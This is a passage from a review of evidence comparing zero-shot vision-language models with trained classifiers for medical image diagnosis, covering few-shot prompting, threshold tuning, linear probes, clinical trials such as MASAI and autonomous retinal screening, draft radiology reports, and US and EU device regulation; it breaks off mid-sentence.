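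Age may matter much more than these labels. *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* (2025) reports how often each of three older models recognised a collapsed lung in all three attempts. ChatGPT-4o did so for 70 per cent of patients over 12 but only 21 per cent of younger children. The rate fell from 65 to 13 per cent for Claude 3.5 and from 57 to 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0. The younger group had only 24 children, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The age groups may also have differed in the size of the collapse, which would affect the comparison because ChatGPT-4o found large collapses in adults about twice as often as small ones.

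## What a small number of labels adds

Most of the studies so far compare a model that gets no labelled images with a network that gets hundreds or thousands. Many hospitals are in between and could afford to have a radiologist label fifty to a few hundred images. Researchers have tried several ways of using so few labels, and some change the comparison a great deal.

### Longer reasoning without labels

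One option needs no labels, only more computing time per image. Besides asking a model the same question 16 times, Byun and colleagues tested a method with two steps. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision first wrote 16 descriptions of the image from a prompt that mentioned no disease. A language model then turned each description into a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the score was the share of positive diagnoses.

This raised the AUROC on slides of bowel tissue from 0.56 for a single direct answer to 0.65. On retinal photographs, the AUROC reached 0.71, no better than asking the direct question 16 times. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer lowered the AUROC on both. The neutral wording of the first prompt also mattered, because the model was more likely to invent signs of the disease when the prompt asked only for those.

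These scores are still too low to be useful. Byun and colleagues did not test a trained network, but Poyrazer and colleagues fitted small classifiers to other retinal photographs, and these scored about 0.98 on images from the same source.

### A threshold from labelled images

In *Does Bigger Mean Better?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used labels to adjust only the cutoff of a zero-shot model. They compared BiomedCLIP with a small trained network on two public sets of chest X-rays. The pneumonia set has 4,708 images for training, 524 for validation and 624 for testing. The tuberculosis set, from Shenzhen, has only 662 images, which the team split 60/10/30.

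The trained network had three convolutional layers and 285,634 parameters. It took images of 64 by 64 pixels, while BiomedCLIP took images of 224 by 224. The team wrote five sentences for each class, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", and averaged their embeddings. By default, BiomedCLIP picks the class whose average is closer to the image's embedding, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The team then tried many thresholds on the validation images and kept the one with the highest F1 for each disease. The chosen thresholds were 0.076 for pneumonia and 0.020 for tuberculosis.

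The counts in the table are calculated from the published accuracy, the published F1, and the numbers of ill and healthy cases in each test set.

| Task | System | F1 | AUROC | Diseased X-rays flagged | Healthy X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Trained network | 0.880 | 0.931 | 386 of 390 | 101 of 234 |
| Pneumonia | BiomedCLIP, default threshold | 0.775 | 0.923 | 251 of 390 | 7 of 234 |
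| Pneumonia | BiomedCLIP, tuned threshold | 0.884 | 0.923 | 347 of 390 | 48 of 234 |
| Tuberculosis | Trained network | 0.783 | 0.876 | 85 of 101 | 31 of 98 |
| Tuberculosis | BiomedCLIP, default threshold | 0.481 | 0.857 | 32 of 101 | 0 of 98 |
| Tuberculosis | BiomedCLIP, tuned threshold | 0.768 | 0.857 | 73 of 101 | 16 of 98 |

A small example shows why the threshold changed F1 but not AUROC. Suppose three ill patients score 0.60, 0.20 and 0.09, and three healthy ones score 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags only the first ill patient, and F1 is 2 / (2 + 0 + 2) = 0.50. At 0.08, it flags all three ill patients and one healthy one, and F1 rises to 6 / (6 + 1 + 0) = 0.86. The AUROC depends only on the scores, which are the same at both thresholds. The ill patient scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC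 is 0.89.

Tong and colleagues conclude that a tuned BiomedCLIP can match or outperform a trained network. Their pneumonia result doesn't fully support this, because they report no threshold tuning for the trained network, which clearly needed it. The network missed only 4 cases of pneumonia but flagged 101 of the 234 healthy X-rays, so a higher cutoff would probably have improved its F1 too. The network also had a slightly higher AUROC than BiomedCLIP on both tasks.

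I would put more weight on how small that AUROC lead was. Training on 4,708 labelled X-rays put the network only 0.009 ahead of a model with no task-specific training, though a larger network with sharper images might well have done better.

The tuned BiomedCLIP is no longer strictly zero-shot, because tuning used 524 labelled images to set the pneumonia threshold and about 66 to set the tuberculosis threshold. The tuberculosis threshold was the lowest value the team tried, so a lower one might have worked better. A clinic couldn't simply copy these thresholds, because F1 depends on the share of images that show the disease, as *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) also points out. The threshold with the best F1 can therefore change with that share, which was 62 per cent in the pneumonia test set.

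### Examples in the prompt

A chatbot has no threshold to adjust, but the user can put labelled images in the prompt. This method, called few-shot prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Haupt and colleagues suggested it as the next step for images of children's wrists, and it had already worked in pathology.

*In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. On one set of lymph node images, GPT-4V without examples recognised all the tumour tissue but also misclassified 80 per cent of the normal tissue as tumour. With ten examples, it recognised 80 per cent of the normal tissue correctly. It also beat image classifiers that the researchers had trained on the same ten examples, though ten images are very few for training a classifier.

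Ayhan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Data-Efficient Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with a stronger classifier, RETFound, which was pretrained on 904,170 retinal photographs and which they fine-tuned on the IDRiD photographs. Gemini's accuracy was 0.64 with a short prompt and 0.75 with a detailed description of what to look for. Adding ten similar examples of healthy eyes and ten of diseased ones raised its accuracy to 0.84, compared with 0.85 for RETFound. Gemini's stated confidence was less reliable, differing from its accuracy by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.08 for RETFound.

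The method used twenty examples for each new photograph but needed about 460 labelled images, because the software searched all those outside the test set for the most similar ones. With randomly chosen examples, Gemini almost never matched RETFound. But the search could also cause errors. For one diseased eye, it returned mostly normal-looking examples, and Gemini classified the eye as healthy, although it had classified the same eye correctly with random examples.

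RETFound may not have been the best model to compare against either. When Nouyed and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same collection, RETFound's balanced accuracy was 18 percentage points below MedSigLIP's.

*In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with open models that run on a laptop. Its larger test set had ten classes, including burns, bruises and pressure wounds. Gemma 4 26B classified 65 per cent of the photographs correctly with either no examples or ten random ones, and 87 per cent with the ten examples most similar to each photograph.

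Gemma did more than copy the labels of similar photographs. A simple vote among those photographs, without a language model, was right 71 per cent of the time, and Gemma corrected 63 per cent of the vote's mistakes. Several smaller models did worse than the vote. However, the team chose the test photographs at random, so other pictures of the same wound may have been among the examples, which would make the method look better than it is.

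Accuracy levelled off at about eight to ten example images, but the waiting time kept growing. Another model, Qwen 3.5 27B, took 25 seconds per photograph with ten examples and 44 seconds with twenty.

Few-shot prompting seems to help less with locating disease precisely. In *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), it only modestly improved how well GPT-4 and GPT-5 located findings on chest X-rays, and both remained less accurate than a trained network.

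### Simple classifiers on frozen features

Labels can also be used to train a linear probe, which made a much larger difference on mammograms than in Google's tests of MedSigLIP. *Mammo-CLIP* (Ghosh et al., 2024) trained an image-text model on mammograms and their reports, then tested it on a separate public collection. The scores for calcification and mass are AUROCs, and the breast density scores are accuracies.

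| Task | Zero-shot | Probe, 10% of labels | Probe, all labels | Whole model fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mass | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Breast density | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The image features evidently contained most of the information needed, but matching them with sentences failed to extract it. A tenth of the labels recovered most of it, and the rest added between 0.02 and 0.06.

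Breast density, the proportion of dense tissue, matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour. In *Comparison of ConvNeXt and Vision-Language Models for Breast Density Assessment*, Molina-Roman, Gómez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of sorting mammograms from a hospital in Monterrey, Mexico, into the four density grades. BiomedCLIP's accuracy was 0.47 zero-shot and 0.64 with a linear probe. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network fine-tuned end to end, reached 0.73. Both trained systems used the same balanced set of about 450 images per grade, with roughly 1,300 images in total used for training.

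The zero-shot result may be worse than it looks. The team scored BiomedCLIP on "the entire dataset", and before balancing, 47 per cent of the images belonged to a single grade, "heterogeneously dense". If that was the set they used, a program that always gave this answer would have had the same accuracy, and its weighted F1 would have been 0.30, almost identical to BiomedCLIP's 0.31. ConvNeXt's reported F1 of 0.78 can't be an average over the four grades, because the paper also gives 0.78 as the highest F1 for any single grade.

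Far more labels may not raise the accuracy much further. In *Toward explainable AI approaches for breast imaging* (2025), do Rêgo, Malheiros and colleagues adapted BiomedCLIP with 96,995 images and reached an accuracy of 0.74, although on different patients. The task is difficult partly because density grades are subjective. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), three radiologists matched the reference grade in 37, 59 and 68 per cent of cases. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet and Muse Spark, scored between 51 and 57 per cent without training on the task. Recent chatbots are therefore already within the range of human readers here, though the readers themselves often didn't match the reference grade.

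A linear probe can use features from a general-purpose model instead of a medical one. Khoiwal and McMillan (2024), in *Embeddings are all you need!*, fitted simple classifiers to features from the original CLIP and from a ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs. With CLIP's features, the AUROC was 0.96 and 0.91 on two sets of skin lesions and 0.85 on eye diseases. It was only 0.75 on chest X-rays and 0.51, no better than guessing, on distinguishing malignant from benign breast lesions.

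Khoiwal and McMillan argue that such features can replace conventional training. But they took their benchmark scores from an earlier paper, and beating those scores proves little because they were as low as 0.49 on one of the skin sets. They also call the method "training-free", although the classifiers on top of the features were trained on labelled images. The results do suggest that features from everyday photographs carry over well to skin images, which are also photographs, and badly to mammograms.

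A few labels add less where sentence matching already works. *MedMoE* (2025) reports that a medical image-text model reached 78.3 per cent accuracy on a public set of chest X-rays using no labels, and 81.1 per cent with a linear probe trained on one per cent of the labels.

### Fine-tuning and unfamiliar images

Fine-tuning the whole model usually gives the highest score on the task it was tuned for, but the benefit may not carry over to other images. An October 2026 study, *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, tested both current general-purpose models and tuned local ones on checking whether two brain scans of the same person line up. This task doesn't involve diagnosis, so the scores don't carry over to finding disease.

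The main test had 104 pairs of MRI and PET scans, half of them misaligned. The researchers displayed each pair either as a blend of the two scans or as outlines from the MRI drawn over the PET scan. On the blended images, GPT-6 Astra was right 87.5 per cent of the time without examples and 97.1 per cent with one example of each kind.

Those two examples made an even larger difference to GPT-5.4, which improved from 54.8 to 92.3 per cent. Without them, it detected only 10 per cent of the misaligned pairs and raised no false alarms. The examples may have worked like BiomedCLIP's new threshold, by making the model more likely to report a problem. However, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 83.7 to 60.6 per cent with the examples.

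The outlines were harder, and no general-purpose model exceeded 75 per cent without examples or 87.5 per cent with them. After training on up to 2,143 scan sessions, both a ResNet-18 and MedGemma 4B exceeded 98 per cent. They matched or beat the best general-purpose model at every training size except 21 subjects for ResNet-18 and 43 for MedGemma.

Both tuned models also did reasonably well on outlines over a different type of MRI scan, though their performance fell as the training set grew. Neither worked on the blended display, where MedGemma classified every pair as aligned. GPT-6 Astra handled both displays without tuning. A tuned diagnostic model could fail in the same way if a hospital changes its scanner or viewing software.

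Labels were also unusually easy to produce in this study. The researchers created misaligned pairs by shifting or rotating scans they had already checked, a method that can't produce labelled examples of tumours.

### How many labels it takes to overtake zero-shot use

The wound study gives the most direct evidence because Martvel and colleagues trained ordinary networks on growing numbers of labelled photographs and tested zero-shot models on the same images. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B, the best zero-shot model; ConvNeXt-Tiny, a trained network; and Qwen 3.5 27B with ten retrieved examples. For label counts below the full set, the ConvNeXt-Tiny and Qwen scores are averages over five random selections. The zero-shot score doesn't depend on the number of labels.

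| Wound set | Labelled images available | Zero-shot | Trained network | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | 305 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Ten classes | 610 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Ten classes | 914 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Ten classes | 1,219 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Nine classes | 118 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Nine classes | 235 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Nine classes | 353 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
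| Nine classes | 470 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained network matched zero-shot use at about 300 labelled photographs on the first set and 120 on the second, or roughly 30 and 13 per class. With twice as many, it was clearly ahead. But a hospital with that many labels would have done even better by using them as a pool of examples for a language model. This method's advantage over the trained network shrank as the number of labels increased, and on the full nine-class set it was only 3 of the 90 test photographs.

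The number of labels a trained classifier needs to overtake a zero-shot model depends on how good the zero-shot model is. The zero-shot models tested on wounds were small enough to run on a laptop, and a stronger model would presumably keep its lead until more labels were available. In the study of congenital heart disease, classifiers trained on 34 to 73 scans performed much worse than Gemini 4 Argon.

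For chest X-rays, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, measured how linear classifiers on frozen features improve with more labels. They covered 21 findings, with 5 to 1,000 positive X-rays per finding and five normal ones for each positive. They then described the improvement with a formula:

AUROC(n) = α − β / n^γ

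Here n is the number of positive X-rays, α is the level at which the curve flattens, and β and γ set how far below that level it starts and how fast it climbs. The team fitted the formula to results from no more than about 50 positive X-rays, then used it to estimate how many a classifier would need to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

With features from XraySigLIP, an image-text model for chest X-rays, the estimated number of labels needed to reach a score of 0.90 was 8 for lung fibrosis, 15 for fluid in the lungs and 34 for air around the lungs. It was 2,365 for an enlarged heart and more than a million for a broken collarbone. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, 16 of the 21 findings were projected to need more than a million labels or never to reach 0.90. The choice of starting model can therefore matter far more than a few hundred extra labels.

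Some of these estimates are too optimistic. The formula predicted that 67 positive X-rays would be enough for collapsed lung tissue, but the measured AUROC with all the available X-rays was only 0.81. The study also has no zero-shot baseline, so it can't show how many labels a trained classifier needs to outperform a zero-shot model.

A hospital can find that point for its own task with little extra work. It has to label some images anyway to check whether a zero-shot model works on its patients, so it could fit a linear probe on some of them and compare the two on the rest.

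## Evidence from patient care and the rules for diagnostic software

Trained classifiers have much stronger clinical trial evidence than vision-language models (VLMs). One helped radiologists find more breast cancers in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, and others screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor checking each result. In the main studies of VLMs in live care, the models only drafted reports, which radiologists then corrected and signed. Developers had also trained these models for that task, so they were not zero-shot.

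### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this practice with reading supported by Transpara, a commercial trained classifier. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests.

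The final results came out in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of the two methods. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers are often aggressive, and the screening missed some of them.

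| Measure | With Transpara | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the software would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate with Transpara was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its goal. The 12 per cent drop could be due to chance, because the confidence interval includes 1, although Lund University presents the drop as a further benefit.

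The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with Transpara and 262 without it, which matches the 29 per cent increase that Lund University reports. But interval cancers fell by only 11, so many of the 76 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ tumours, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. This makes it less likely that harmless tumours explain most of the increase.

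Transpara also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, so the hospitals did not have to trade accuracy for time.

Few developers could afford a trial of this size, but smaller trials can leave the main question unanswered. An interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 participants found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that even this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

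### Retinal screening without a doctor's review

Diabetic retinopathy is the only disease for which trained classifiers already work without a doctor reading the images. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports during the same visit whether the patient needs to see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* stresses that such a system selects patients for referral and does not make the final diagnosis. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional.

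The first system of this kind was IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the evidence for it, from a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. A newer product, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph per eye and works with a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes the three studies behind AEYE-DS's two FDA clearances. In all four studies, the reference was an independent reading centre's grading of a fuller set of images of the same eyes.

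| Study | Camera | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients with usable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR pivotal trial | Desktop | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 93% | 91% | 99% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% | 89% | Over 99% |

Both companies had to beat minimum scores fixed in advance, which for AEYE-1 were 82 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity. The studies also used the software as a clinic would, with operators who had never photographed a retina and patients who had not previously been diagnosed with the disease. Laboratory comparisons on public image collections do not test software under these conditions.

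AEYE-DS looks more sensitive than IDx-DR, but the evidence is weak. The percentages from AEYE-1 correspond to 53 of 57 diseased patients flagged, with a confidence interval of 83 to 97 per cent, which includes the result for IDx-DR. The paper's title mentions over 1,200 patients, but AEYE-2 re-examined 317 people from AEYE-1, so fewer than 900 different people took part. The manufacturer employs most of the paper's authors.

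Even at this accuracy, about four in ten referrals from AEYE-1 were false positives, because only 12 per cent of the patients had the disease. That is acceptable when a positive result leads to a visit to an eye doctor, but it would be much harder to accept if the result led straight to treatment.

One randomised trial has tested whether screening by autonomous software gets more patients examined. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an immediate examination by the software or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all 81 people in the first group had been examined, compared with 22 per cent of the second group.

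Much of that gap comes from examining patients on the spot. A camera in the same clinic, with a human reading the images remotely, might have achieved nearly as much, and Wolf and colleagues recommend testing that. The software flagged 25 participants, 16 of whom then saw an eye doctor. Its specificity was 79 per cent when judged against a retina specialist's review of the images, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flags were false alarms. The trial therefore supports using the software to reach patients who would otherwise go unexamined more than it supports using it as a precise test for young people.

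Authorisation has not led to wide use in the United States. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the first two authorised systems handle less than 0.1 per cent of the country's retinal screenings. They blame low accuracy, slow imaging and the frequent need for eye drops to widen the pupils, though they are describing competitors' products. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

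### Draft reports in live radiology

Unlike a classifier, a system that drafts reports describes everything on the image in words, and the radiologist edits the text instead of dictating it. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 American hospitals, between November 2023 and April 2024.

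The hospitals had built the model themselves and trained it on their own X-rays and reports. It has about 211 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Its inputs are the current X-ray, an earlier one for comparison, the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist on duty.

Radiologists took an average of 189 seconds per report before they had the model and 160 seconds with its drafts, a reduction of 15.5 per cent. Colleagues who did not use the model showed no such change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the difference. But the hospitals did not assign the model at random, and the radiologists who used it may have been those most likely to benefit.

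Other radiologists then rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. There were 17 later corrections among the 11,980 reports written with the model, and 16 among the same number written earlier. These results are reassuring about radiologists working with the model, but they are weak evidence about the drafts themselves, because the radiologists edited them heavily. The changes were equal to 31 per cent of the draft's words in a typical chest report and 63 per cent in reports on other parts of the body.

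One part of the study did test the model without human help. The team used its drafts to search 97,651 X-rays for unexpected cases of pneumothorax serious enough to need a call to the patient's doctor. The search ran in the background and sent no alerts. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met these criteria, and 56 of its 78 flags were real pneumothoraxes. A flag typically appeared 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists typically made their calls after about 24 minutes. The model would be useful for moving urgent X-rays up the queue, but a hospital that relied on it alone would have missed nine patients. In eight of those cases, the radiologist had called the finding small, suspected or uncertain.

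*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design with far fewer patients. At three Chinese hospitals, two junior radiologists independently wrote a report on each of 296 patients, one with a draft from the model Janus-Pro-CXR and one without. A senior radiologist reviewed both and issued the final version. The draft shortened the work from 148 to 121 seconds, and expert raters gave reports written with it a mean quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written without it.

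Bai and colleagues had built the model by fine-tuning DeepSeek's open model Janus-Pro on more than 390,000 chest X-rays. They also tested Janus-Pro without this training, along with ChatGPT 4o, on 300 older X-rays. Among the reporting studies, this comes closest to a test of zero-shot use.

| Model | Trained for chest X-rays? | Mean quality score of its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-CXR | Yes | 3.22 |
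| ChatGPT 4o | No | 1.70 |
| Janus-Pro | No | 1.57 |

The raters could easily recognise the reports of the two untuned models by their style, which may have lowered those scores, but style alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Janus-Pro-CXR also relies on more than a language model to make its diagnoses. A smaller expert model analyses the X-ray first and passes its findings on, so the system combines the two approaches instead of replacing one with the other.

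The largest study comes from Aidoc, an Israeli company that sells AI to radiology departments. Its new product, First Read, drafts complete reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) carries the company's announcement of the preliminary study, which covered more than 20,000 cases. Specialists who did not know which reports had involved First Read found errors likely to matter to the patient in 2.4 per cent of CT reports written with it and 4.4 per cent of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3 and 4.8 per cent.

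If the result holds up, it will be important, because the Northwestern study found a gain in speed but none in accuracy. The announcement describes the cases as peer-reviewed, meaning that other radiologists checked the reports, not that a journal reviewed the study. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, they may have used it on easier cases, and a comparison of error rates would then overstate the software's benefit.

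### Zero-shot models on real hospital records

A large study has tested zero-shot models on real patients' records, though only after the patients had gone home. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) gave ten general-purpose models the records of 539 inpatients from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a public hospital in Johannesburg. The records contained scans, radiologists' reports, laboratory results and doctors' notes. Pairs of senior specialists reviewed 300 of the cases and agreed on the correct diagnosis for each.

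All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses, both for accuracy and for the safety of the care that would follow. GPT-5.1 scored highest, and the ward's diagnosis beat it in at most 18 per cent of cases. GPT-5 Mini came within 5 per cent of the top score and cost about two US cents per patient, which would matter to a hospital with few specialists.

Several features of the study make the result less clear than it looks. The researchers picked 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward doctors disagreed about them. The ward doctors had written their notes for daily work, often without the list of alternative diagnoses that counted towards the score. Three of the ten models formed the jury that did most of the scoring, so they scored their own diagnoses. However, Bassett and colleagues found no sign that any of the three favoured its own diagnoses,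 and the jury's scores agreed with the expert panels' scores more closely than those of a second group of human experts did.

The ward also did worst on the 139 cases that the researchers chose largely at random, so the selection of difficult cases can't explain the whole result.

The study is much less informative about how well the models read images, because they were given the radiologist's findings. Adding the radiology reports to the images raised scores by only about 6 per cent, but even without the reports the models had the patient's history and test results. Results from the Japanese board examination showed that text alone can give a model most of what it needs to make a diagnosis.

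Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a diagnosis for only about 65 per cent of patients, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time and many CT and MRI examinations contain more. The accuracy scores leave out the patients who got no diagnosis. The dates of the runs are also in some doubt, because the paper places them all in October 2025 but lists a version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November.

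Nobody acted on the models' answers, so the study can't show whether patients would have fared better. No zero-shot model diagnosed patients without a clinician's review in the clinical studies described above. Every autonomous system with trial evidence is a classifier trained for a single disease.

### Intended use and the FDA

Device law explains part of that pattern. In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that support doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. A program sold to find fractures on X-rays is therefore a device even if a radiologist checks every answer.

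A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell diagnostic software. If a similar device is already on the market, the company can apply for clearance by showing that its own device is substantially equivalent to it. For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, it can use the De Novo route, as the maker of IDx-DR did.

Both routes depend on the "intended use", the purpose the maker claims for the product in labelling, advertising and other statements. For diagnostic software, the claim typically specifies the disease, the type of image, the patients and the user. It limits what the evidence has to cover. The system in Wolf and colleagues' trial, for example, had no FDA clearance for patients aged 21 or under, so the trial tested it outside its cleared use.

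A general-purpose chatbot fits this scheme badly because its maker makes no diagnostic claim. The model answers both medical and non-medical questions, and no company could test it on every disease a user might ask about. OpenAI or Google can offer a model that describes an X-ray without marketing it for diagnosis. But a company that builds a fracture detector on top of the model and sells it to hospitals has made a diagnostic claim and needs evidence for it.

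Such a company could in principle fix one model version and one prompt and test the combination like any other device. Keeping that combination fixed would be difficult. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, but a company that rents its model from another firm may not know what those changes will be. The model behind a hospital product could also become unavailable, as happened to Miki and colleagues when Google withdrew a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

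The FDA has cleared software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks. Aidoc's First Read has the same underlying architecture as the company's triage software for abdominal CT, which the FDA has already cleared, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. Triage software moves scans with suspected urgent findings up the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan, so its clearance is not a precedent for a model that answers any question about any image.

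First Read has a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but not permission to sell. MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting* notes that the designation covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays and that First Read remains investigational. Aidoc presents the product as a way to save radiologists time, and radiologists make the final decision on each report.

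### European law and the providers' terms

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. It covers software intended for diagnosis and explicitly excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

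The regulation lets hospitals make and use a device in-house under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A hospital that trains its own classifier for a rare disease could qualify more easily than one that builds a fracture detector, because fracture detectors are already on the market.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Makers of such systems have to control the quality of their training data, keep records, and design the software so that people can oversee it. These duties were to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. Diagnostic software needs approval under the device regulation in the meantime.

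Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, mainly to document how they trained them. Those duties don't include showing that a model can read a scan. If a company or hospital gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, the Act can make that organisation responsible as its provider. A hospital that uses a chatbot to detect fractures could therefore take on obligations that the chatbot's maker doesn't have.

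The model makers' own terms also limit medical use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed medical diagnosis as a high-risk use and required a qualified professional to review the output before anyone relied on it. Google's 2025 terms for developers using Gemini were the strictest of the three. They prohibited use in clinical practice and any use that needs a device regulator's approval.

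These companies also sell healthcare products under separate contracts, and they often revise their terms, so a hospital must check which version applies to its account. Open models remove the risk that a provider will withdraw a version, but they still require evidence. Google offers MedGemma as a starting point for developers and warns that the model's output is not meant to inform a diagnosis directly without further validation and adaptation.

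## Arguments for and against using zero-shot models in diagnosis

The usual argument for image-text models is that they learn from reports that doctors write anyway. *PatchCLIP enables region specific contrastive health record and image joint training* makes this argument by contrasting photographs of cats, which anyone can label, with chest X-rays, which take a radiologist with years of experience to label.

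### Costly labels and rare diseases

That advantage has shrunk because language models can turn the same reports into labels. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, had GPT-4o fill in a checklist of findings from German reports on collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays. GPT-4o did no better than chance on images of children's wrists, but it got 98.6 per cent of 61,488 checked labels right when reading text. The team then trained ResNet50 networks on such labels. For elbows, the mean AUROC was 0.80 at their own hospital in Aachen and 0.79 in Cologne. The networks did best on common fractures (0.95 for a broken collarbone) and worse on rare findings.

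Labels taken from reports also miss whatever the radiologist left out. Kooklan (2026), in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, compared Claude Opus 4.5's reading of knee MRI reports with the labels that specialists gave 58 of the same scans. For tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, the two agreed almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996). But of the 35 knees in which the specialists saw excess fluid, the reports described it as absent in 13 and didn't mention it in four. An image-text model trained on these reports would learn from the same omissions, so they are not a reason to prefer such a model to a trained classifier. A network trained on the report labels detected the fluid better than the labels themselves did, with an AUROC of 0.957 against 0.820.

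The case for zero-shot models is stronger for rare diseases, because there may be too few images to train a classifier. In the study of congenital heart defects, Gemini 4 Argon easily beat classifiers trained on a few dozen scans. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, suggests as future research that medical VLMs could also write labels and synthetic reports, which image generators would use to make extra training examples of rare diseases.

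A few labels don't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) accept that medical VLMs reduce labelling costs, but point out that rare categories are affected most when a model has only a handful of examples to adapt to. They let the model assign provisional labels to unlabelled images, which cut the labelling effort by at least half.

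The difficulty that remains is testing. To measure a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within five percentage points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, a hospital needs about

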